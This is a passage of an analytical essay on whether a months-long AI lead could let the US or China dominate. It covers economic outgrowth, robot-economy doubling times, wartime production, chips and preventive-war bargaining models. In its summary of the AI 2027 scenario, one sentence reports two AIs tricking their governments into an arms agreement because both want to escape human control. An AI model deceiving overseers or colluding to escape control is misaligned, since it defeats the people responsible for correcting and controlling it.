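| Weak links, computer industry | 9.6% in 2040 | 5% | All machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry |
| GATE with all three changes, 40% of tasks | 12% | 6% | AI needs no robots |
| GATE by default, 30% of tasks | Over 20% | About 10% | AI needs no robots, and investment is enormous |

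None of these leads amounts to dominance. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether growth will be explosive, which matters greatly for living standards, but a six-month head start would not be decisive at the growth rates either side usually cites. A decisive lead would require growth far above 30 percent a year or a much longer head start.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, considers the longer head start in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He uses the same equation for accelerating growth, in which larger economies grow faster.

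In one of his examples, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At 3 percent growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies then speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. A two-year doubling time looks far easier to achieve than the 27.5-day one, but only because the lead, L, is 14 years instead of six months.

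Those 14 years measure the size of the economy, not who has the better AI. At market exchange rates, America's economic lead over China is about as large as the one in the example. But China's economy is larger after adjusting for its lower prices, and the adjusted figure is arguably the better measure of how much it can build at home. On that measure, the same argument implies that China would outgrow the United States if both got advanced AI at about the same time.

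Trade makes it harder for any one country to outgrow the others. Countries that trade with one another share inputs and inventions, so Davidson expects the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, to grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and everyone else continued, the others would form an economy three times as large, and the American share of world output would shrink towards insignificance. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

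Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900, and a similar multiplication would lift the United States to about 70 percent. The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries, acquired an empire on the way and never came close to producing half of the world's output. A country with 1 percent of world output also has far more room to multiply its share than a country with 25 percent.

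An alliance could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent, so they would lose their majority if Australia left. Members might also hesitate for fear that their allies would later outgrow them. If 51 of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, but Europe would have to trust America not to treat it later as both had treated China.

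No country is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its former level. A leader with 60 percent of world output would then keep that share. But the losses might well be unequal. If only the leader's output fell to a third, its share would drop to 33 percent and it could no longer outgrow the others. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that a country might accept some lost growth if it expected to recover quickly.

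### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. Followers can copy what the leader has to invent, as Japan and China did during their decades of rapid growth. Just by announcing o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, OpenAI made such systems much easier to reproduce. A rival can also train its own models on the outputs of an AI it rents, or buy a robot and take it apart.

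The leader's own companies would spread the technology too. AI is worth most to people who have factories and workers for it to direct, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to build robots with the machines they already have. The robots and the factories that build the next generation would then be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban some of American companies' most profitable sales. The problem is even greater with China, which has more manufacturing than any other country.

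In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that copying would be too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's economy develop a hundred times faster, human engineers elsewhere would still need months to understand a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they could make it. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would hold most of the secrets. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing.

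Davidson assumed that other countries would have powerful AI of their own or could rent it, while the critic assumed that they would have nothing comparable for months or years. For the United States and China, the question is how well AI that is six months behind could copy the leader's technology. At today's pace of progress, it would do this quite well. If AI were improving itself extremely fast, the follower's AI might only match an excellent engineer while the leader's AI did work that no engineer could follow.

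The critic also doubted that the leader would sell its best AI. It could sell its second-best, which would still be better than anything else on the market. Rivals could then earn a lot by supplying materials and labour but still be unable to buy what they needed to catch up. Holding back the best AI is more plausible if one company or the government controls it. If several American companies have it, each will be tempted to sell it before the others do.

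Foreign suppliers would have some bargaining power. ASML could reject the leader's terms and wait six months for the follower to make a better offer. The critic thought the leader could buy ASML or lure away its suppliers and build the machines itself. Davidson expected that to take many months even with far better AI, which could use up the whole lead. A wider embargo would hurt the leader most at the beginning, while it still depended on foreign materials and machines to build its own robot industry.

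Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the effort would most likely come from the United States and its allies, extending their limits on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind, though a small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try. He calls his views tentative and notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

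He also leaves war out of the essay, so his conclusion is about economic dominance only.

### Resources in space and the race to build

An economic lead might not last, because technology may have limits and rivals could catch up once the leader reached them. Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have an advantage that no rival on Earth could match.

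This argument explains how a lead could become permanent better than it explains how a country would get one. If countries claimed space resources in proportion to their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output would end up with 60 percent of the new energy. It would increase its share only if arriving first let it exclude the others, and Davidson leaves open whether it could. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, though a treaty might not restrain a country that was already dominant.

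On Earth, the leader would have to outbuild everyone else before its AI lead ran out. Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company has $1 trillion of factories and equipment and nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake it, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. Davidson initially thought the company would probably fall short because he expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later found faster doubling more plausible because the company's AI might already be far better than AGI.

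A country could grow much more slowly and still catch up, because it starts with much more capital. If the United States had a quarter of that $400 trillion and the rest of the world's capital did not grow, American capital would have to triple in nine months to catch up, which means doubling about every 5.7 months. The country's whole stock of factories, power stations and roads would have to grow at that rate, so building a few automated plants very quickly would not be enough.

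## Engineering estimates of a rapid robotic buildout

Doubling American capital every 5.7 months would be faster than the first doubling in the best-known estimate for a robot economy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that the first doubling would take about a year and argues that later ones could take days or weeks. They present it as a rough research note, published to get feedback.

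They expect the industrial explosion to start after AI has begun to speed up its own research. Office work produces documents that AI can learn from, while data on physical work are expensive to collect. A company can run millions of copies of an AI once it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of robots even if it had a perfect design. A country could therefore have AGI for some time before it had many robots, and until then its AI would have to rely on people for physical work.

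### Workers directed by AI

In the first stage, manual workers carry cameras and microphones, and an AI watches each job and gives instructions. It might talk an untrained person through wiring a machine, rearrange a factory's work or coordinate hundreds of crews on a building site. This needs hardly any new equipment, so it could begin soon after AGI.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, so the estimate includes a factor of two for AI advice that makes everyone as good as the best. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so it includes a factor of three for better management. It adds another factor of two for office workers who move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. The product is 12, which Davidson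 and Hadshar round down to ten.

Economists have measured the gaps between workers and between firms, but AI advice might not close them. A top firm often has newer machines or richer customers, which advice can't supply. It may also hire better workers, so multiplying the two factors would count some of the same advantage twice. Adding labour also helps less if the number of machines stays fixed. By a common rule of thumb, output then grows with the two-thirds power of labour, so quadrupling effective labour would raise output only about 2.5 times. The total gain would be about 7.5 times rather than 12, and smaller still if mines and power stations couldn't keep up.

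### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until the factories together could produce everything they contain. No single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robot doubling time in two ways, both assuming today's machinery and unlimited cheap AI to run it.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new factories and machines, the sector could have duplicated itself in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. This ignores the cost of human labour, but robot factories could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think matters more. They then divide the two years by two to four because AI would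 manage the factories better, which gives six months to a year.

The figures for output and equipment are official statistics, but dividing by two to four is a guess, and without that step the answer would be two years. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year from $400 trillion of physical capital, so by the same reasoning it would need nearly four years to duplicate that capital. That estimate is too pessimistic, because much of the capital is housing, which robots don't need. The right figure for today's technology is probably between two and four years.

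The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because such fast growth would require building new factories quickly. They then halve that estimate because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

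They give the second method less weight, and it deserves little. A Chinese factory worker earns perhaps a third as much as an American one, so the same robot would take 15 months to pay for itself in China, even though it would assemble just as many robots there. Wages also depend on how scarce workers are, so the hundred-millionth robot would bring in less money than the first.

The paper's main text gives a result of about a year, but an appendix concludes "a few years, rather than months or decades". For support, Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years. But the number of phones can double without any doubling of the mines and machine-tool makers needed to produce them.

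### Shorter doublings and very small machines

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper with experience, so they looked at other industries. In chemicals, energy and electrical goods, costs have typically halved after one to ten doublings of production. For the whole economy, it takes about three doublings. They think robots will need one to five. The table starts from a doubling time of one year.

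| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time until robots double every three months | Growth in robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 years | 4 times |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 64 times |
| 5 | 7.5 years | About 1,000 times |

With the middle value, the number of robots would double every six months only after three years of building. By then, a rival seven months behind would have had equivalent AI for almost two and a half years.

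The third stage is manufacturing with microscopic machines. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface relative to their volume through which to absorb materials. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar consider bacteria too simple but treat flies and rats as evidence that machines able to follow complex instructions could double in days or weeks. But rats can produce only more rats, and they depend on food that other organisms produced. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself and also help assemble a power station. The comparison with animals suggests that physics allows very fast doublings, but it is almost no help in predicting when anyone will achieve them.

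They also ask whether robots would fill the Earth before their numbers could double that fast. If each robot used 100 watts, like a human body, 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. Extending the learning trend that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory can double in a second, so the trend must end at some point. The energy figure is also optimistic, because solar panels with 20 percent efficiency would have to cover a quarter of the planet's surface, an area nearly as large as all its land.

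| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and average workers | 1.5–2 times | Measured |
| Gap between best and average firms | About 3 times | Measured |
| AI closes both gaps | Fully | Guess |
| Output and capital of American factories | $2.6 trillion and $5.4 trillion | Measured |
| Gain from AI management of robot factories | 2–4 times | Guess |
| Humanoid robot's work compared with a person's | 6 times | Arithmetic for the longer hours, guess for the rest |
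| Doublings needed to halve a robot's cost | 1–5 | Analogy with other industries |
| Fastest possible doubling | Days or weeks | Analogy with animals |

### War production and construction times

Countries at war have sometimes increased production about as fast as the first robot doubling would require. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, collects several cases. The right-hand column gives their wartime growth rates as doubling times.

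| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

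But each of these is a single product, and governments took the workers, metal and factories for it from other uses. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Its total industrial output only about doubled in the same period, even though roughly one worker in seven was unemployed at the start. The industrial explosion requires the whole industrial base to double, including the mines and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar's first doubling would be about four times as fast as the American war economy's.

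New factories also took time to become useful. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941, completed the first bombers there in autumn 1942 and reached its target of one bomber an hour in 1944. AI could have shortened planning and worker training, but Ford would still have had to put up the building and install the machines.

Denain and Rivière found that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, with a minimum of six to nine, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. The best option in the West is to convert an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months.

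Build times for power stations and mines vary more. A solar farm can be ready within about a year, and China builds nuclear reactors in five or six years. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, took about ten years each. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to first production, but most of that time is spent on exploration, studies and permits, and construction takes a few years.

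A simple equation shows how much these delays matter. Suppose an automated base makes a fraction *r* of its own value in new equipment each year, and the new equipment starts working after a delay of *d* years. The base then grows at a rate *g* given by

g = r × e^(−gd),

and doubles every 0.69/g years.

| Delay before new capacity works | Doubling time if the base makes its own value in one year (r = 1) | Doubling time if it takes two years (r = 0.5) |
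|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 17 months |
| 9 months, a fast Chinese factory | 13 months | 22 months |
| 2 years, a Western factory | 20 months | 29 months |
| 5 years, a Chinese reactor | 31 months | 43 months |

Delays lengthen the doubling time by less than one might expect, because the existing base keeps producing while new plants are being built. Still, a one-year doubling time is near the fast end of the table, and one to three years is a better range for the first doubling.

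Present growth in robots is a poor guide to how fast a buildout could go. Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate the number would double in eight years. Denain and Rivière estimate that humanoid production has been doubling every six months. However, makers produced only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

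Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots can do most manual work by the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. They think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million humanoids that each did the work of six people would equal 60 million workers, nearly five times as many as American manufacturing employs. That would be a huge addition to any country's industry, but it would come three years after the breakthrough. The estimates assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that help build robots, so they are low for a world with AGI.

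### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a much faster buildout. In one of its two endings, an American company has superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and releases it to the public in mid-2028. America and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive most rules. Displaced workers move there for high pay and build factories while AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones make a million robots a month. A fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, but the zones grow faster because they can trade with everyone else. By 2030, the zones have spread over large parts of the ocean.

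A million robots a month is 12 million a year. If these are humanoids, production in the scenario takes about six months to reach a rate that Denain and Rivière consider optimistic after three years. But the scenario doesn't specify the type of robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners, so the production rate alone isn't enough to estimate how much work the robots could do.

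*AI 2027* argues for a one-year doubling time on the grounds that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But cars are much easier to make than the presses and machine tools that produce them, and the factory gets its steel from other plants. *AI 2027* also basically agrees with Forethought's analysis of robot doubling times, so their similar estimates are not independent.

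Even in this scenario, the leader does not use its robots to defeat China. China's AI is three months behind in November 2027 and much weaker by mid-2028, yet both countries have large arsenals of new weapons in 2029, when they agree to stop building them. The agreement turns out to be a trick by the two AIs, which both want to escape human control. The scenario evidently does not treat conquest as the necessary result of a lead of a few months.

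The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, on measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 percent. At 65 percent, AI would fully automate programming in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029, instead of doing both during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. If robot production still reached a million a month one year after superintelligence, it would do so around mid-2031. The grading covers only AI, so it does not test the scenario's predicted pace for the robot stage.

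### Parts, materials, permits and skilled workers

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, distinguishes between obstacles that could slow AI research, such as a shortage of computing power, and obstacles that could stop AI from changing the economy quickly, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Better algorithms may help with the first kind, but a robotic buildout also has to overcome the second.

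The tightest shortage would probably be in reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière calculate that if robot makers took the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as they build now. Highly dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, but early robots could use simple grippers, which are good enough for many warehouse jobs. Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, and manufacturers could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand were high enough. AI might also design robots that need fewer of them.

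Bulk materials would not be a serious constraint at first. Ten million humanoids weighing 60 kilograms each would contain 600,000 tonnes of material, well under 1 percent of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. Specialized materials would matter sooner, especially the rare-earth magnets in electric motors. China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. After it began to require export licences in April 2025, Elon Musk said the rules had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. Bulk materials would become a serious constraint once the robot economy was large enough to need its own mines and steelworks, which could happen within a few years if the number of robots doubled every year.

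Governments can waive permits, which is the main purpose of the special economic zones in *AI 2027*. Waivers are easiest to imagine in a crisis. After Pearl Harbor, American wartime agencies took control of scarce materials and ordered car makers to stop making cars. A government that wanted to use a seven-month lead in AI would have to act as fast without an attack to justify it, and despite objections from local residents, unions and companies in other industries.

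Skilled workers are also scarce. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory by about a year, blaming a shortage of people who could install its equipment. AI direction seems best suited to removing this obstacle, since it could give every worker expert guidance on the job. The number of workers needed is also manageable. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

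Their estimate of the floor space may be too optimistic, though. They base it on RoboFab, an American humanoid factory with a target of 10,000 robots a year, and assume that it will reach 60 percent of that target. RoboFab now makes 150 to 500 a year, so its output from the same space would have to rise at least 12-fold. Otherwise, building the ten million humanoids would take far more factories and workers than estimated.

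### Where the two countries start

China starts with a much larger physical base. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, while American factories installed almost 38,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed nearly 130,000, little more than a third of China's total. Chinese companies supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in China, so the country can make many of its own.

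| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Almost 38,500 | 354,000 |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 323 | 193 |
| Electricity capacity added in 2025 | 53 gigawatts | 543 gigawatts |
| Time to build a new factory | 2 years or more | 6–12 months |
| AI computing capacity, with China's as 1 | About 7 | 1 |

The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* shows that American factories have more robots per worker. This suggests that American manufacturers are better at automating, or that high wages give them more reason to. In a race to build, however, the total number of robots and the industry that supplies them matter more.

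China's lead over the United States in electricity is smaller than it looks. China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to official data reported in Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). In the middle of 2025, developers still planned to add 64 that year, according to an earlier survey by the same agency, so American plans are a poor guide to what gets built. About 15 of the 53 gigawatts were batteries, which store electricity but don't generate any, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Electric Generating Capacity Expected to Reach Record High in 2026* (2026).

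Most of China's new capacity generates power only part of the time. pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports 315 gigawatts of new solar power and 119 of wind, together 80 percent of the capacity added. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of the year but only 22 percent of its electricity output, according to the State Council of China (2026). The increase in electricity use is a better measure of growth. Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026) puts consumption at 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, up 5 percent, which equals about 57 gigawatts of extra power running continuously. China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has much more experience of adding capacity quickly.

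America also depends on China for small electric machines. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells about 40 percent of the world's four-legged robots, and Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent. Chinese firms make most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and magnets in drones assembled elsewhere. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, cutting it off from its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone for several months. An American buildout would have to replace such suppliers while demand for their parts was rising fastest.

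### Computing power and the number of AI workers

America's main advantage is in chips. A company can copy a trained AI for free, but every running copy needs chips to do its thinking. A language model does about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The number of copies that can run at once is therefore roughly

(chips × useful calculations per chip per second) ÷ (2 × parameters used × tokens per second).

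For example, a million chips that each do 300 trillion useful calculations a second could run 15 million copies of a model that uses 200 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens a second. If the model used ten times as many parameters and worked ten times as fast, they could run only 150,000. A country with seven times the computing power could run seven times as many copies of the same AI, or a similar number of copies of a much more demanding one.

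Extra copies of an AI model bring diminishing returns in research. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 200,000 copies of a model in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working 30 times as fast. They speed up the company's progress on algorithms only fourfold, partly because the research has other bottlenecks. Extra copies would be more useful for directing factory workers, since a million workers can each benefit from their own adviser.

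A shortage of chips would hurt China most in supplying AI to its factory workers. China has more than 100 million manufacturing workers, while the United States has nearly 13 million. With one-seventh of the American computing power and about eight times the workforce, China would have less than a fiftieth as much AI per worker. It could partly make up for this with smaller models, because telling someone how to fit a pipe takes much less computing power than designing a new engine. The American advantage is also vulnerable, because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and a Chinese blockade of the island could cut the United States off from new ones.

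### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could reach AGI second and still win the industrial race. An authoritarian government can more easily move workers, clear land and override objections. One listener objected that a planned economy lacks market prices, which show what people want and how much they will pay. That would be a serious problem for an economy that makes consumer goods, but a smaller one for a state that mainly wants more factories and weapons.

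The growth equation above gives a rough idea of how large an AI lead China could overcome. Suppose both countries start with equal industrial bases that can each produce their own value in goods in a year, but new factories take nine months to build in China and two years in America. China's base would double every 13 months and America's every 20. If America got AGI seven months earlier, China would overtake America about 15 months after getting AGI itself. China would catch up sooner if it started with the larger base.

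American policy could change this result. Converting car plants would remove most of the difference in construction times for the first few years. Better AI might also make up for slower construction. If it made American factories twice as productive as Chinese ones, America's base would double every 14 months despite the two-year delays, almost as fast as China's. Sabotage of China's factories, or a tighter blockade on chips, could also delay China by more time than its faster construction saves.

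Industrial output alone would not guarantee military dominance. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice as large as its rival's might equal a 30-year lead in technology, presumably because advanced economies take about that long to double. But an economy that doubles over 30 years also improves its technology, while one that is twice its rival's size may just have more of the same factories. China's manufacturing output has exceeded America's since about 2010, yet its first stealth fighter entered service 12 years after the F-22. Output matters most for cheap weapons that a country can lose in large numbers, such as drones, where China's manufacturing lead is already greatest.

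The claim that China could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race is therefore plausible if China lags by several months and has enough chips to run the AI. A lag of several years would be much harder to make up. With the same construction times and a three-year American lead, China would need more than six years after getting AGI to overtake America, whose industrial base would by then be about 55 times its original size.

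## Models and exercises on the stability of near-parity

A country that expects to fall behind in an industrial race has a reason to act before its rival finishes building. Chinese leaders might fear that American AI will soon make their forces obsolete, and American leaders might fear that China's factories will outproduce theirs. Slow conversion could make near-parity safer because it postpones the weakness each side fears, but it also gives the worried side longer to consider an attack.

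### Why a declining state might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The other, which political scientists call the commitment problem, is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement. A rising state might promise not to exploit its future strength, but Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore start a preventive war.

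In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large and rapid a shift in power has to be for this to happen. Suppose the rising state would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war today and an 80 percent chance after the shift. War would destroy 20 percent of everything in dispute, and both governments value each year's benefits 5 percent less than the previous year's. If the declining state fights now, it has a 60 percent chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so it expects 48 percent of the total. After the shift, the rising state could expect 64 percent from fighting and would accept no less, leaving its rival 36 percent. Until then, the rising state can offer its rival at most everything in dispute as compensation.

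If the shift takes one year, that offer is worth little, because the first year is only 5 percent of the total value. The declining state would get at most 39 percent by waiting, so it fights. If the same shift takes ten years, the first ten years are worth 40 percent of the total. The declining state could then get up to 62 percent by waiting and has no reason to fight. In general, the declining state prefers war if

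(1 − d)(vⁿp₂ − p₁) > d,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, n is the number of years it takes, d is the share that war destroys, and v is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if the shift takes longer than about four years.

A slower shift in power reduces the incentive to fight only because governments care more about the near future. If they discounted the future by 1 percent a year instead of 5, the declining state would fight even over a shift that took 20 years. For extremely patient states, the number of years no longer matters, and Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning.

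The destructiveness of war matters just as much. In the version for patient states, a war that destroys 20 percent of the value at stake is worth fighting only if the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. This is a strong reason to expect two countries with secure nuclear weapons not to start a preventive war, unless one of them thought AI was about to make its own weapons useless. Sabotage that destroyed only 5 percent would be worthwhile for a shift of little more than five points if it settled the contest for good, but damage to a data centre would probably only postpone the shift.

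*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's two explanations of war to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It claims that there is a significant risk of war before either side builds superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. That follows if superintelligence would change the military balance almost at once. The same reasoning would give a much lower risk if armies needed ten years to benefit from it.

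### What slow conversion does to the incentives

A short lead gives a smaller military advantage, and gives the rival much less to fear, when armies convert to AI slowly. Suppose a fully converted army would have a 90 percent chance of beating one that has not started, two equally converted armies would each have a 50 percent chance, and the advantage grows evenly with the gap in conversion. If conversion takes 60 months, a leader that starts seven months early is never more than 12 percentage points further through conversion than its rival, which raises its chance of winning by about five points. If conversion takes six months, the leader finishes a month before the rival starts and has the full 40-point advantage for that month.

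Even the 40-point advantage would not satisfy Powell's condition by itself, because it would disappear as the rival caught up. To meet the condition, the rival would also have to expect the leader to use the advantage to gain something permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would allow this. They suggest that dominance might require AI many steps ahead of a rival's, because a very advanced AI that could defeat today's AI might still be unable to defeat a system only slightly weaker than itself.

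Delay also gives the rival time to copy the technology, build up its own forces or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, and that stopping a determined state from stealing a model would require the fifth. They doubt that companies could reach the higher levels within a few months. A successful theft could restore the balance without fighting, as Soviet spies helped to do during the American nuclear monopoly. But the rival might instead sabotage or bomb a data centre.

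Visible preparations can make war more likely. In 1914 Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917. The German foreign secretary later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff, had urged him that spring to bring about a war before Russia was ready. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the First World War. The three years of warning gave German leaders time to negotiate, but evidently also gave some of them a reason to fight sooner.

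In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state that can see its rival preparing a large shift in power may deter it by threatening to attack. War becomes more likely when the preparations are hard to see. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this kind of deterrence for AI, with each country ready to sabotage any project aimed at sole control of superintelligence. This works only if a rival can recognize such a project in time and damage it without starting a larger war. A rival would get years of warning from new chip plants and weapons factories, but might get almost none from a better model running in an existing data centre.

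If one country turns AI into economic and military power faster than the other, the country with the better AI may be the one losing ground. Kahl and Mitre think this could happen to the United States, because American security agencies lack early access to the latest models, while China leads in robots and is pioneering "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers. If American leaders expected China's advantages to outweigh their lead in models, they would have a reason to use the lead before it lost its value. Chinese leaders could meanwhile fear that American models would soon overcome the delays in putting AI to use. Each side would then think time favoured the other, which is the most dangerous combination, and near-parity would be much safer if each thought time favoured itself.

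Slow conversion also leaves AI capability unused, and a crisis could bring some of it into use quickly. An army might already have models that could plan attacks or run thousands of cyber operations, but keep them off its networks because of testing rules. Steckler found that war would remove many such rules but do much less about missing factories and trained staff. Estimates of a country's strength based on what its forces use in peacetime could therefore be badly wrong where rules are the main limit and about right where factories or staff are.

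Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy's cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Suppose two rivals are equally strong, but each secretly believes that its unused AI would raise its chance of winning a war to 60 percent. If war would destroy 10 percent of the value of what they are fighting over, each expects to get 54 percent of the original value by fighting, and no settlement can give both of them that much. This is Fearon's problem of private information rather than the commitment problem. Each side could reassure or deter the other by revealing its unused capability, but doing so might also help the other counter it.

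A reserve that works best in a surprise attack also creates an incentive to strike first. In Powell's model, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power just as economic growth does. If war destroys 20 percent of the value of what is in dispute, bargaining between two patient, equal states breaks down once striking first would raise either side's chance of winning above 62.5 percent. Rendall and colleagues report a later argument by Fearon that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike might still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

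### Li Gan's model of a pause

Computing power can also build up unused. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November, describes two countries that agree to stop developing better AI but keep adding chips. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but each country becomes able to advance faster if it cheats. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to test proposals such as the AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause by the United States and China.

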